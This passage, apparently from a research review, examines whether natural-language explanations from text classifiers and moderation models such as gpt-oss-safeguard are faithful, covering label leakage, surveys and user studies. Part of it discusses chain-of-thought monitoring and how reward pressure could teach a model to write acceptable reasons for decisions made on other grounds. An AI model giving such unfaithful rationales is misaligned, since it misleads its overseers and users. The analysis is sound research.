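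A single instruction made the Qwen models mention most missing tests. It also cut the share of claims that used a missing test as evidence from about 2% to 0.1%. Claims about what a missing test would change were much harder to get right because the narrator's input didn't contain the answer. The Qwen models predicted a change in 71% of these claims, but the prediction moved by 0.10 or more in only 26% of cases. By that threshold, a narrator that always wrote "this test would not change the prediction" would have been right about 74% of the time, more often than the Qwen models were even after revision. The same constant answer would have been right for about 83% of Claude's claims, so Claude's 82% accuracy with the template was no better than this baseline. Its accuracy reached 99.9% after revision because the checker had the answer and sent it back.

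Revision did not improve claims about direction. The checking program recognised only 120 claims about direction or ranking in a sample where the judges found 8,615 about direction alone, because reports often express direction through headings and lists instead of complete sentences. Of the 50 reports whose annotations a physician had confirmed, 27 contained a wrong direction or a misstated fact about the patient, and the program caught none of these errors. A larger narrator helped more. With the template, 74% of direction claims were correct for the smallest Qwen model and 92% for the largest. These figures rely on the judges. Kamalov could compare the judges with only 24 of the confirmed reports, and one judge had drafted the annotations that the physician confirmed.

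Errors in the scores also carried over into the explanations. Kamalov estimates that each one-unit increase in phantom share doubled the odds that a Qwen model would cite a missing test as evidence. A unit is presumably the full range from 0 to 1, so switching from the best to the worst way of handling missing data would raise the odds by only about 8%.

The Qwen models also made the opposite mistake. When no test was missing, 3% of their reports said that one was, and the instruction to name missing tests made this more common. It never happened with the fixed template, which had a field where the narrator could write "none".

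### Generators trained on human explanations

A trained generator learns from examples that each contain a text x, its label y and a human-written explanation e, so it doesn't need word scores. One well-known source is e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset with 549,367 sentence pairs by Dhaini and colleagues' count. As in the earlier race dog example, the label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

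Sun divides the systems that use such data by the order in which they produce the label and the explanation:

- Predict-then-explain: p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)
- Explain-then-predict: p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)
- Joint generation: p(y, e | x)

Here p(e | x, y) is the probability that the system writes explanation e given the text x and the label y. The other terms have analogous meanings.

In a predict-then-explain system, a classifier chooses the label, and the generator then receives the text and that label. The developer can attach the generator to an existing classifier without changing its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about generators that imitate human explanations applies here, because the label may be the only information the generator gets from the classifier. If the invented sentiment classifier labels a review "positive" because of "grandmother", a generator that receives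 only the text and label has no information about that reason. It can just as easily produce an explanation for "negative", because p(e | x, y) is also defined for labels that the classifier rejected. Some later systems, such as G-TEx and CLUE, also give the generator highlights from the model.

A joint system uses one model to produce both the label and the explanation. WT5, from 2020, builds on T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another, so its output text contains both the label and the explanation. Training maximises the product of p(yᵢ, eᵢ | xᵢ) over all the examples, where xᵢ is the input text, yᵢ is its label and eᵢ is its explanation. Mendez Guzman and colleagues report that WT5 achieved the best results of its time on both classification and explanation quality when it had a relatively large number of examples with explanations.

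This requirement is a serious limit because specialist fields rarely have anything close to e-SNLI's half a million pairs. Mendez Guzman and colleagues list a dataset on modern slavery with 989 texts, and they conclude that systems like WT5 are out of reach for high-stakes fields where such data is scarce. RExC, a joint system from 2022, adds background knowledge to ground its explanations. Sun notes that joint training can make labels and explanations more consistent. Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, because a model can write a sentence that fits its label without having used the reason in it to choose the label.

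In probability theory, the three formulas are equal, since p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) and p(e | x) · p(y | x, e) are two ways of writing p(y, e | x). Suppose a system responds to one review with three possible outputs:

| Label | Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| positive | "The acting is superb" | 0.7 |
| positive | "The plot is thin" | 0.1 |
| negative | "The plot is thin" | 0.2 |

A predict-then-explain system could produce these by choosing "positive" with probability 0.8 and then writing about the acting with probability 0.875. An explain-then-predict system could write about the acting with probability 0.7 and then always choose "positive". Both give 0.7 for the first row, and similar calculations give the other two. An observer who sees only the outputs, however many there are, can't tell whether the label or the explanation came first. The order matters only because it determines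 what information the system could have used at each step.

### Why writing the explanation first does not make it the reason

An explain-then-predict system generates an explanation before it chooses the label. Mendez Guzman and colleagues describe several such designs. In a simple version from 2020, a generator based on GPT-2 writes the explanation, and a separately trained RoBERTa classifier predicts the label from it.

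LiREx, from 2021, adds a first step that highlights words in the input for the generator to use in writing its sentence. The highlights are "label-aware", meaning they depend on a candidate label. The generator therefore writes a sentence in support of a candidate label before the final label is chosen.

ELV, short for "explanations as latent variables", trains a generator and a BERT classifier together. It treats the explanation as a hidden step between the text and the label, so that

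p(y | x) = Σ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e),

where the sum runs over all possible explanations. No program can list every possible sentence, so ELV uses an approximate method that alternates between estimating good explanations and improving the two models. According to Mendez Guzman and colleagues, generators of this general type need far fewer human-written explanations than WT5 does.

In all these designs, the explanation can influence the label without giving the reason for it, because the wording of an explanation often reveals the label. This is called label leakage. For example, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" has the form "X is not usually Y", which suggests a contradiction whatever X and Y are, and a sentence that begins "Just because" usually leads to the label for "neither". If the generator has in effect selected a label before it writes, its sentence can pass that label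 to the classifier, which only has to recognise the form. The probability of each final label is then the probability that the generator selected it, and the system works as predict-then-explain even though its diagram shows the opposite order.

A classifier that responded only to form would treat "A violin is not usually in someone's soup" the same way as the sentence about the race track. The label would depend entirely on the sentence, but the sentence's content would make no difference.

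Training can encourage leakage. In a system with a hidden explanation, like ELV, the exact rule for judging a candidate explanation once the correct label is known would be

p(e | x, y) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e) / p(y | x).

This favours sentences that make the correct label more likely, for whatever reason. Suppose the generator is equally likely to write the sentence about the race track or "The second sentence contradicts the first". If the correct label has a probability of 0.7 given the race-track sentence and 0.99 given the other, the rule assigns 59% of the weight to the other, even though it gives no reason for the label. Training on human-written explanations makes the generator more likely to give real reasons, but the wording of those explanations often reveals the label too.

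A classifier that receives both the text and the explanation, as in p(y | x, e), can also ignore the explanation. A developer can prevent this by withholding the text, as in the GPT-2 design, but then the explanation has to contain everything the classifier needs, and leakage (wording that gives away the label) becomes more useful. Mendez Guzman and colleagues note that even an irrelevant or false explanation may contain information that helps the classifier, and that the classifier will use it. A later measure, the leakage-adjusted score, is meant to correct for leakage.

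In 2019, Liu and colleagues tried to tie explanations more closely to predictions by adding an "explanation factor" to the training objective. Mendez Guzman and colleagues say the factor reflects how close the generated explanation is to a human-written one and how relevant it is to the input. They present it as a way to make explanations faithful, but it seems more likely to make them plausible, since neither quantity measures what the classifier used.

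### Large language models that explain their own labels

A large language model can explain its labels without a set of human-written explanations for the task. The operator provides the text and some instructions, and the model writes its reasons before the label, after it, or both. When the reasons come first, as a chain of thought r, the formula is p(r | x) · p(y | x, r), the same as for explain-then-predict. Sun points out, however, that chain of thought began mainly as a way to improve answers to problems with several steps.

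Written reasoning can be expected to matter more when a task needs intermediate steps. In a long calculation, the model may need the intermediate results it has written down. Classifying a post that contains an obvious threat may need no such steps, so a model can write several paragraphs of reasoning that don't affect its decision. The reasoning can also leak the label, as a trained generator's sentence can.

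Content moderation is where written reasons have become a product feature. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the moderation model described earlier, in October 2025 in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's guide recommends asking the model to decide first and then justify the decision in a sentence or two. If x stands for the policy and the content together, a full response has the probability

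p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) · p(e | x, r, y).

The model generates the chain of thought r before the label and the short justification e after it, so of the two, only the chain of thought could have influenced the label. An operator who keeps only the final record, with its one-sentence justification, discards the chain of thought.

The guide describes gpt-oss-safeguard as able to "tell you why it made the decision it made" and recommends it for systems that need to be auditable. It also states that asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no measurements. Since the model writes the rationale last, any such benefit would have to come from the request, which is in the prompt from the start and could change the chain of thought. OpenAI's release announcement says developers can review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

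The technical report that accompanied the release, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), is more cautious. It warns that the chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. A moderator could therefore read a clear account of how a post broke a rule that isn't in the policy. The report gives no rate for such errors.

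OpenAI attributes the problem to its decision not to train the chain of thought directly, which it made in part to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. If training rewarded reasoning that looks good to a reader, a model could learn to write acceptable reasons for decisions it made on other grounds. Not training the chain of thought directly avoids that pressure, but it doesn't make the reasoning accurate.

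OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI concludes that this taught the tool to reason about how the policy leads to a judgment. But the reward, as described, depends on the judgment, so reasoning that misreads the policy and still reaches the right label would earn the same reward as reasoning that applies the policy correctly.

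The model also writes reasons for labels that are wrong. In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once, and one wrong label counted as a failure. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of texts, Safety Reasoner on 52.2%, and GPT-5, which newer general-purpose models have since surpassed, on 43.2%. The test is strict, but an operator who applies many policies together should still expect a good number of fluent justifications for wrong labels. Justifications that are merely plausible would help to hide these mistakes, whereas faithful ones would help the operator find them by showing, for example, which rule the model had misapplied.

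OpenAI has continued to support gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026, it released a set of policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for the model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

Other developers have started to train models for the link between reasons and labels. *ConsisGuard* (2026) notes that written rationales can be post-hoc or only weakly connected to a model's decision, and argues that a moderation model's rationale must apply the policy correctly and its decision must follow from that rationale. A model could fail the first condition by misquoting a rule on hate speech and then labeling the post exactly as the misquoted rule requires. It could fail the second by interpreting the rule correctly and then giving a label that contradicts it. *ConsisGuard* trains for agreement both in the written text and in the model's internal processing. Agreement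 in the text is easier for an operator to check, but on its own it would not rule out that the model fitted its rationale to a label it was going to give anyway.

Moderation models may also seldom need the reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small relative of BERT, which writes no reasoning, matched a much larger moderation model that does. To rule out other differences, the researchers also trained the same underlying language model to output the verdict directly. It performed as well as it did with the training recipe of GuardReasoner, a moderation model that writes a chain of thought first. They suggest that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve the results, or that moderation never required it. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect on the label in models that write it, since two models can reach the same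 label in different ways. But it removes one argument for trusting the text, namely that the model could not have classified the content so well without it.

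## What literature surveys report about the use of natural-language explanations

Surveys differ widely on how common natural-language explanations are. Cambria and colleagues concluded that "only a handful" of recent works on explainable AI had considered such explanations or could generate them. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, found them in nearly half of the recent papers that used large language models in fields outside language research. Both findings can be true because the surveys cover different years and define natural-language explanations differently.

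### Few free sentences before prompting

Cambria and colleagues asked whether explainable AI, not only for text classifiers, was ready to be presented to users in natural language. They searched Google Scholar for papers from 2006 to 2021, combining terms such as "interpretable machine learning" with terms such as "verbalization" and "text". After excluding papers from lower-ranked journals and conferences, they had 70 left. They define natural-language explanations as text in "plain English or other human languages" and list highlighted words separately, as "word annotation".

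The survey describes all 70 selected papers as making use of natural language, yet it concludes that only a handful considered or produced explanations in natural language, mostly from templates. It gives no exact number. Perhaps the search term "text" brought in papers that explain decisions about texts without using sentences. The survey's detailed comparison covers 17 works. Several of them explain image recognition or product recommendations, and only two describe systems that can hold a dialogue with the user.

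*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, by Vilone and Longo (2021), classifies explanations into five formats, one of which is text. Vilone and Longo searched Google Scholar for three general phrases, such as "explainable artificial intelligence", and found about 170 peer-reviewed publications. They then followed the bibliographies until they found no new articles. They left out studies that only applied an existing method to a particular problem, so a format that many people used but few developed further would look rare in their review.

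Surveys of language processing tend to use the word "rationale", and they count highlights as natural-language explanations. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) reviewed how researchers had used rationales across language tasks. They searched for "rationalization", "explanation", "justification" and "explainable NLP" and selected 33 publications from 2007 to early 2022 in which rationales were a main part of the method. They define a rationale as a natural-language explanation that a system either copies from the input or writes itself. They label all nine articles on sentiment analysis and text classification as extractive, meaning that the explanations are highlights. In the three articles on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations are all free sentences.

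Some of these labels look wrong. Gurrapu and colleagues call the 2019 system with the "explanation factor" extractive, but Mendez Guzman and colleagues list what appears to be the same paper among systems that generate sentences. Gurrapu and colleagues also call a system that describes a program's moves in the video game Frogger extractive, although it had no input text to copy from. Their survey probably undercounts free sentences, but correcting a few labels would still leave highlights well ahead in text classification.

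Mendez Guzman and colleagues focused on text classification and compared methods, datasets and ways of evaluating explanations. Their Google Scholar search for "rationales", "natural language explanations" and "rationalization" led to 88 peer-reviewed publications from 2007 to 2023. They report that researchers used free sentences less often than highlights, mainly because coherent and accurate sentences are harder to generate. Their tables of representative papers list 25 papers for highlights and nine for free sentences, with two papers in both groups.

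The yearly number of papers in Mendez Guzman and colleagues' survey peaked in 2021 and had fallen to 13 by 2023, while research on explainable AI as a whole kept growing. Most work on evaluation concerned highlights. They knew of no published study in which domain experts evaluated explanations in their intended application. The studies they found with human participants used simpler tasks.

Datasets show the same preference for highlights. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) surveys how researchers collect and use explanations from the people who label training data. The search covered papers up to 2023 that used terms such as "annotator rationales" or cited a 2007 paper by Zaidan and colleagues, who had asked annotators to highlight their reasons. Annotators only highlighted text in 33 of the overview's 43 entries,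 only wrote free text in four, and did both in six.

The effort involved may explain part of this. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that highlighting at most doubles the time an annotator needs for tasks like sentiment classification, and that free text may take longer and is harder to evaluate. Their method also favoured highlights, because they started from a paper about highlighting and mainly covered tasks with a single input text. This excluded e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that many generators of free-text explanations depend on.

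### The rise with large language models

Calderon and Reichart wanted to know whether developers, doctors, scientists and other groups use different explanation methods. They automated most of the work, which let them cover far more papers than the other surveys:

1. They sent a long list of queries, such as "explaining LLMs" and "NLP transparency", to the paper database Semantic Scholar. They kept 14,676 papers whose title or abstract contained both a keyword about language processing and one about explanation.
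2. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read each title and abstract and judged whether the paper was relevant. This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024.
3. The model also assigned each paper a research field and one main type of explanation method. It answered three times, and the majority answer counted.
4. One of the two researchers labelled 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model on the type of method in 92% of cases.

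The surveys define a natural-language explanation as any text that a system extracts or generates to justify its own prediction. This includes highlights and chains of thought, but not sentences in which one model explains another model's decision.

The table shows the number of papers over the whole decade, then the shares for 2023 and 2024. In each pair of percentages, the first is for papers that don't use a large language model and the second is for papers that do. "Language research" here includes the rest of computer science.

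| Type of method | Language research, 2015–24 | Other fields, 2015–24 | Language research, 2023–24 | Other fields, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word scores, except LIME and SHAP | 491 | 200 | 37.4% / 19.4% | 41.9% / 24.3% |
| LIME and SHAP | 65 | 49 | 6.3% / 3.3% | 17.5% / 4.3% |
| Natural-language explanations | 222 | 77 | 10.9% / 30.8% | 6.2% / 48.7% |
| Analysis of the model's internals | 335 | 41 | 22.0% / 25.8% | 9.4% / 6.1% |
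| All types, including others | 1,495 | 514 | 100% | 100% |

Over the decade, natural-language explanations were the main method in 299 papers, or 15%, compared with 40% for word scores of all kinds. In language research, the share of natural-language explanations rose from about 10% in 2017 to about 25% in 2024, while word scores other than LIME and SHAP fell from about 45% to 30%. Calderon and Reichart's years run from June to June, so their figures end in mid-2024 and exclude more than two years of rapid growth in the use of language models.

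In their introduction, they write that papers outside language research use natural-language explanations nearly half the time. Their figures support this only for papers that use a large language model. The percentages in the last column fit counts of 10 out of 160 papers without such a model and 56 out of 115 with one. That makes 66 of all 275 papers, or 24%. The same calculation gives 21% for language research, so the two groups differ much less overall than they do among papers that use a large language model, where the shares are 48.7% and 30.8%.

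If these reconstructed totals are right, 66 of the 77 papers outside language research appeared in the last two years of the decade. Calderon and Reichart attribute this growth to better text generation and to convenience, since a researcher with little technical skill can get an explanation by asking for it. The rapid adoption concerns them because researchers still disagree about whether such explanations are reliable.

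Natural-language explanations are associated with large language models partly because the definition includes chain of thought, which researchers mostly use with large models. They often use it to get better answers rather than to explain them, and a paper that did so could have been counted if its abstract mentioned "transparency". The increase therefore reflects the growing use of chain of thought to make decisions as well as the growing use of natural language to explain them.

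Which methods are useful also depends on the research field. In medicine and psychology, 66.5% of the papers explained single decisions, which suits patients and therapists who want to understand a particular case. In neuroscience, 25.0% did, and 64% used probing, which tests what information a model's internal numbers contain. Natural-language explanations nearly always concern one decision, so they are more useful in a clinic than in a study of how brains process language.

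### Schemes with no category for sentences

A survey can also miss sentences because its categories have no place for them, as in Cesarini and colleagues' benchmark of word scores and rules. Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, in *Explainable NLLP*, a survey from 2025, examined how researchers explain language-processing models in law. They searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for phrases such as "legal decision prediction", with no limit on dates, and added papers from the bibliographies. They sorted the resulting 40 papers into five types of technique:

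- scores for the importance of features
- simpler surrogate models
- similar examples
- a series of derivation steps
- readable structures such as decision trees

Resck and colleagues took their scheme from a 2020 survey by Danilevsky and colleagues, which predates the wide use of prompted language models. The scheme has no category for free sentences, though one of the 40 papers describes a system that writes "court views" to accompany predicted charges. Resck and colleagues compare these texts to natural-language explanations but file the paper under feature importance and readable structures, so a reader counting from their table alone would find no generated sentences in legal research.

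In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked which explanation methods suit which designs of language model, and they include a category for self-explanation. Their overview table lists 24 methods, of which two are self-explanation methods, two use chain of thought and six produce feature attributions. The table illustrates a classification scheme and isn't a sample of the literature, so these counts are weak evidence of how often researchers use each type.

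Their scheme also groups self-explanation with models like T5, which have separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. Both of their examples build on T5, and one is WT5, the joint system described earlier. For GPT-type models, they discuss chain of thought instead. A moderation model that gives its label and then a one-sentence reason has no obvious place in this scheme, although that is now a common way to obtain an explanation.

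### Why the counts differ

The surveys' definitions and periods account for much of the disagreement:

| Survey | Subject | Material | Period | Do highlights count as language explanations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambria and colleagues | explainable AI | 70 papers | 2006–2021 | no | "a handful" |
| Gurrapu and colleagues | language tasks | 33 papers | 2007–early 2022 | yes | only highlights in the nine papers on sentiment and text classification |
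| Mendez Guzman and colleagues | text classification | 88 papers | 2007–2023 | yes | free sentences less common than highlights |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues | human explanations for text classification | 43 dataset entries | up to 2023 | yes | free text in 10 entries |
| Calderon and Reichart | language models in all fields | 2,009 papers | 2015–2024 | yes, as do chains of thought | 15% of papers, highlights included |
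| Resck and colleagues | law | 40 papers | no limit | no such category | no count |

Suppose four papers explain why a classifier labels "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad" as positive. The first highlights "not bad". The second uses a template to put Shapley values into words. The third trains a separate generator on human explanations, and the fourth prompts a language model to write a chain of thought before its label. Only the chain of thought fits both surveys' definitions. Cambria and colleagues' definition also includes the template and the separate generator, but not the highlight. Calderon and Reichart's definition includes the highlight if the classifier itself selects the words, but excludes the template and the separate generator because the explanation comes from a different program than the decision.

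Calderon and Reichart could not apply their definition as precisely as this suggests. They left the exclusion out of their instructions to Gemini, so the model may have counted some narrated explanations anyway. It also had to assign each paper a single type, so a study comparing SHAP scores with natural-language explanations would appear under only one of them.

Mendez Guzman and colleagues found that the number of papers fell between 2021 and 2023, while Calderon and Reichart found rapid growth. Their search terms probably explain the difference. Mendez Guzman and colleagues searched for three terms, so they would have missed a 2023 paper that asked ChatGPT to justify its labels if it used none of them. Calderon and Reichart's queries name large language models dozens of times and also require a keyword such as "language model", "BERT" or "NLP". Their sample therefore leans towards models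 that can write explanations, and could easily leave out a paper on explaining a spam filter that uses word counts.

None of these surveys counts the papers since 2022 that explain a text classifier's decisions in free sentences, which is the most relevant number here. Calderon and Reichart cover the right years but count free sentences together with highlights and include every language task. Mendez Guzman and colleagues separate the two forms, but their search ends in 2023 and may have missed much of the work with prompted models. Highlights seem to have dominated research on text classification until about 2022, and the use of generated text seems to have grown quickly since, but the size of the change for free sentences alone is unknown.

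### Papers and deployed systems

Counts of papers do not measure use in deployed systems. A social network could generate reasons for a million moderation decisions a day without publishing anything about it, and papers can describe prototypes that nobody uses. Calderon and Reichart also include papers that propose, use or merely discuss a method, whatever they conclude, so an experiment showing that chains of thought are unfaithful adds as much to the rise as a hospital study that relies on them.

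They also call natural-language explanations the "de facto method" for explaining the outputs of large language models. They give no usage figures, but the claim is plausible because anyone who uses a chatbot can ask it for its reasons. They also mention a deployed explanation, Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" tool, but it would affect a survey like theirs only if somebody wrote a paper about it, regardless of how many people had opened it.

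Mendez Guzman and colleagues say that researchers have paid far too little attention to highlights in real-world applications. Their examples are a tool for verifying claims in the legal sector, a classifier of legal documents and an automatic grading system. Moderation models that can write reasons, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are already on the market, but an operator can ask that model for only a label, so its number of users would not be a measure of how many explanations it writes. Measuring deployment would require operators' records of how many decisions came with an explanation, how many people read the explanations and whether anyone acted on them.

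### Are sentences easier for lay readers?

Several surveys recommend explanations written in sentences because, they say, people without technical training understand them more easily. Gurrapu and colleagues argue that word scores and heatmaps require specialised knowledge, whereas a rationale is accessible to anyone who can read it. Their argument rests on familiarity, and they cite no experiment that compares the two with lay readers. The column for evaluation metrics in their tables is blank for all nine papers on sentiment and text classification. It is incomplete, since some of those papers did evaluate their explanations (one used human judges), but it doesn't support the claim.

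Mendez Guzman and colleagues write that studies "have shown" language explanations to be more understandable, especially for people without technical training. They support a similar statement in the body of the survey with two references. One, by Wang and Dou, is itself a survey. The other, by DeYoung and colleagues, introduced ERASER, a benchmark of human highlights with automatic measures of quality. Evidence about highlights would be weak support for a claim about explanations written as free sentences.

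Herrewijnen and colleagues are more careful. They call it "reasonable to assume" that natural language suits non-technical users, because people usually explain their own decisions that way. One of the three works they cite for this is Cambria and colleagues' survey, which refers to other studies in turn:

- Sokol and Flach (2018), by Cambria and colleagues' account, argue that sentences suit a lay audience because the interaction feels natural.
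- Alonso and colleagues (2017) carried out what their title calls an exploratory study of natural language for explaining fuzzy rule-based systems, which are programs that reason with graded rules. Cambria and colleagues cite it for the claim that sentences are more efficient.
- Gkatzia and colleagues (2016) found that generated text improved people's decisions under uncertainty, compared with graphics.
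- Two works from 2020 support the claim that natural language increases trust and acceptance. One is a survey of the social characteristics of chatbots, and the other tested whether an empathic chatbot could improve people's mood after social exclusion.

The studies by Alonso and by Gkatzia and their colleagues come closest to evidence, but neither is about explaining a text classifier. The result about decisions also measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed that an unfaithful explanation can still improve decisions. The chatbot experiment is even less relevant, since a pleasant conversation can improve someone's mood without explaining anything. Greater trust may not be a benefit if the explanation is wrong.

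Calderon and Reichart suggest a different reason why word scores may be hard for ordinary users. A score for every word becomes overwhelming as the text gets longer, and an explanation in terms of a few concepts might give people a better idea of how the system works. If that is right, sentences could work better partly because they are short, and a list of the three highest-scoring words might do nearly as well.

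Sentences may also be easy to read because they leave out anything strange about the model's decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a rationale can be incoherent when the model relies on a shortcut that makes no sense to people. In the first invented example, the true sentence about "grandmother" may well confuse a lay reader more than the misleading one about the acting. A fair comparison of formats would therefore keep the content the same, for example by giving one group the Shapley values for a review and another group a sentence that reports exactly those values.

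## What studies with people have found

One experiment comes close to a fair comparison between word scores and sentences that report them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Martens and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn SHAP values into short narratives. Ordinary users found the narrative more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases, and most understood the model's reasoning much better. But the narratives did not change how often users agreed with the model's decisions.

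Studies with people mostly measure whether participants like an explanation, whether it resembles what a person would have written, and whether it improves their decisions. The first two are aspects of plausibility and the third is usefulness, so none of them measures faithfulness. An explanation can do well on one measure and have no effect on another.

### Ratings of sentences and highlights

Studies usually find out whether people like an explanation by asking them to rate how clear or satisfying it is and how much they trust it, often on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Ratings are easy to collect and show whether people would be willing to read such explanations, but people can give high ratings to explanations that are false or lead them to wrong decisions.

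Cesarini and colleagues' user study compared word scores with rules but did not test explanations written as sentences. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared sentences with highlighted words for detecting fake product reviews in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews and built the answers into a prompt for ChatGPT, which labelled each review as real or fake and gave reasons such as awkward grammar or repetitive praise. The highlights came from a different classifier, through a method that traces a neural network's output back to the input words.

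In the main study, 166 online shoppers saw six reviews, each with both explanations, and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (sentences much better). Sentences won on all six qualities:

- satisfaction: 1.33
- understandability: 1.31
- trust: 1.22
- support for decisions: 1.20
- persuasiveness: 1.04
- low mental effort: 0.83

Most of these six results seem to reflect one general preference, since satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and decision support had one of 0.96. Only mental effort was clearly separate. The questions about decisions also recorded opinions, and Naveed and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at spotting fakes. ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, so the study can't show how people respond to a convincing explanation of a wrong label.

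The task Naveed and colleagues chose suits sentences because fake and genuine reviews use much the same words, and they don't claim that sentences are better in general. The explanations also differed in content, since the highlights only marked words while the sentences gave reasons, which weren't always good. According to one explanation, a toy review was fake partly because the reviewer had bought the toy for a daughter's Christmas and also for a son's birthday. The explanation presented this as a contradiction, but a parent of two could easily have done both.

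One question was which explanation made the AI's decision process more transparent. But Naveed and colleagues had designed the prompt to mirror how people judge reviews, and explicitly not to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. A high transparency rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation shows how the classifier works.

### Resemblance to human explanations

A program can measure resemblance without recruiting new participants, as long as it has human-written explanations for comparison. A simple measure counts shared words:

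overlap = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the generated sentence + words in the human sentence)

One human explanation quoted earlier was "A race track is not usually in someone's yard". If a generator left out "not", its sentence would state the opposite but still have an overlap of 2 × 8 / (8 + 9) = 0.94. "The dog can't run on a track and around his yard at once" is a good explanation, but its overlap is only 2 × 3 / (13 + 9) = 0.27. Widely used measures are more refined than this. BLEU and ROUGE can also count short sequences of words, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning, so it lowers the score of a paraphrase less.

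Even with a better measure of similarity, the score depends on which annotators the researchers asked, because people explain the same label differently. If a second annotator had written the sentence about the dog, and the program compared each generated sentence with its closest human match, that sentence would score 1 instead of 0.27.

The ten people Naveed and colleagues interviewed all had university degrees, but they still relied on a range of sometimes conflicting cues to judge whether reviews were fake, including the amount of personal detail, the coherence of the story, its emotional tone and the reviewer's apparent motive. Two people could call the same review fake for different reasons, and both could be right. Collecting more explanations for each text would cover more of the acceptable reasons, but a model could still generate a sound reason that no annotator had thought of.

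Human explanations may not be the most helpful ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI. They got 72.5% right when ChatGPT-5 had written the explanations and 55.5% when experts had. Scoring explanations by their similarity to the experts' could have marked down the more useful ones.

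Resemblance also has no necessary connection to the classifier, since an annotator explains why a person would choose the label.

### Accuracy and reliance

To measure how explanations affect people's decisions, researchers need cases with known answers. They show explanations to some participants but not others, then compare how often each group decides correctly. They also measure reliance, which is how often people follow the model's output. Following a wrong output is called overreliance.

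With two possible labels, these quantities are related by

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w),

where a is the share of outputs that are right, r is how often people follow right outputs, and w is how often they follow wrong ones. If an explanation raises both r and w by an amount d, accuracy changes by (2a − 1) · d. With a model that is right half the time, the change is zero. With one that is right 70% of the time, following it ten percentage points more often adds four points of accuracy, even if people are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. An average accuracy figure can hide this, so r and w need to be reported separately.

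An earlier experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, shows that an average can hide large differences. Eighty people recruited online, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims as true or false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be deceptive. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. It gave the right verdict on 78% of the 200 claims in the test set.

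| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Explanation with a verdict | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Passages and explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Overall accuracy was 0.74 with explanations and 0.73 with passages, compared with 0.59 for people who saw only the claim. People took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who saw only the claim.

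The figures in the table imply that explanations beat passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Below that, the losses on wrong explanations outweigh the gains on right ones. This assumes people would follow a less accurate model just as readily, but they might become more suspicious once they noticed its mistakes.

Showing participants arguments for both sides reduced overreliance on GPT-3.5, but it also removed much of the benefit when GPT-3.5 was right. Participants then had to choose between two arguments, and a made-up detail could make the false one convincing. For example, GPT-3.5's argument for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked him third in career wins, when he was fifth.

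No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so some of the overreliance may have come from the verdict itself ("true" or "false") rather than from the explanation.

### When the evidence is within reach

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied explanations in a setting where people could easily check them. Each of 208 online participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, labelled each claim true or false and was right about four of the eight. Participants saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to see two evidence documents in the same window.

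One group of 69 participants saw a verdict explanation, which used the evidence to justify the model's answer. A second group of 70 saw an uncertainty explanation, which described where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted and how this affected the model's certainty. A third group of 69 saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research". In early trials, Warren and colleagues had instead asked people whether the claim was true, but they often read the evidence and ignored the AI.

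| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions based partly on the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
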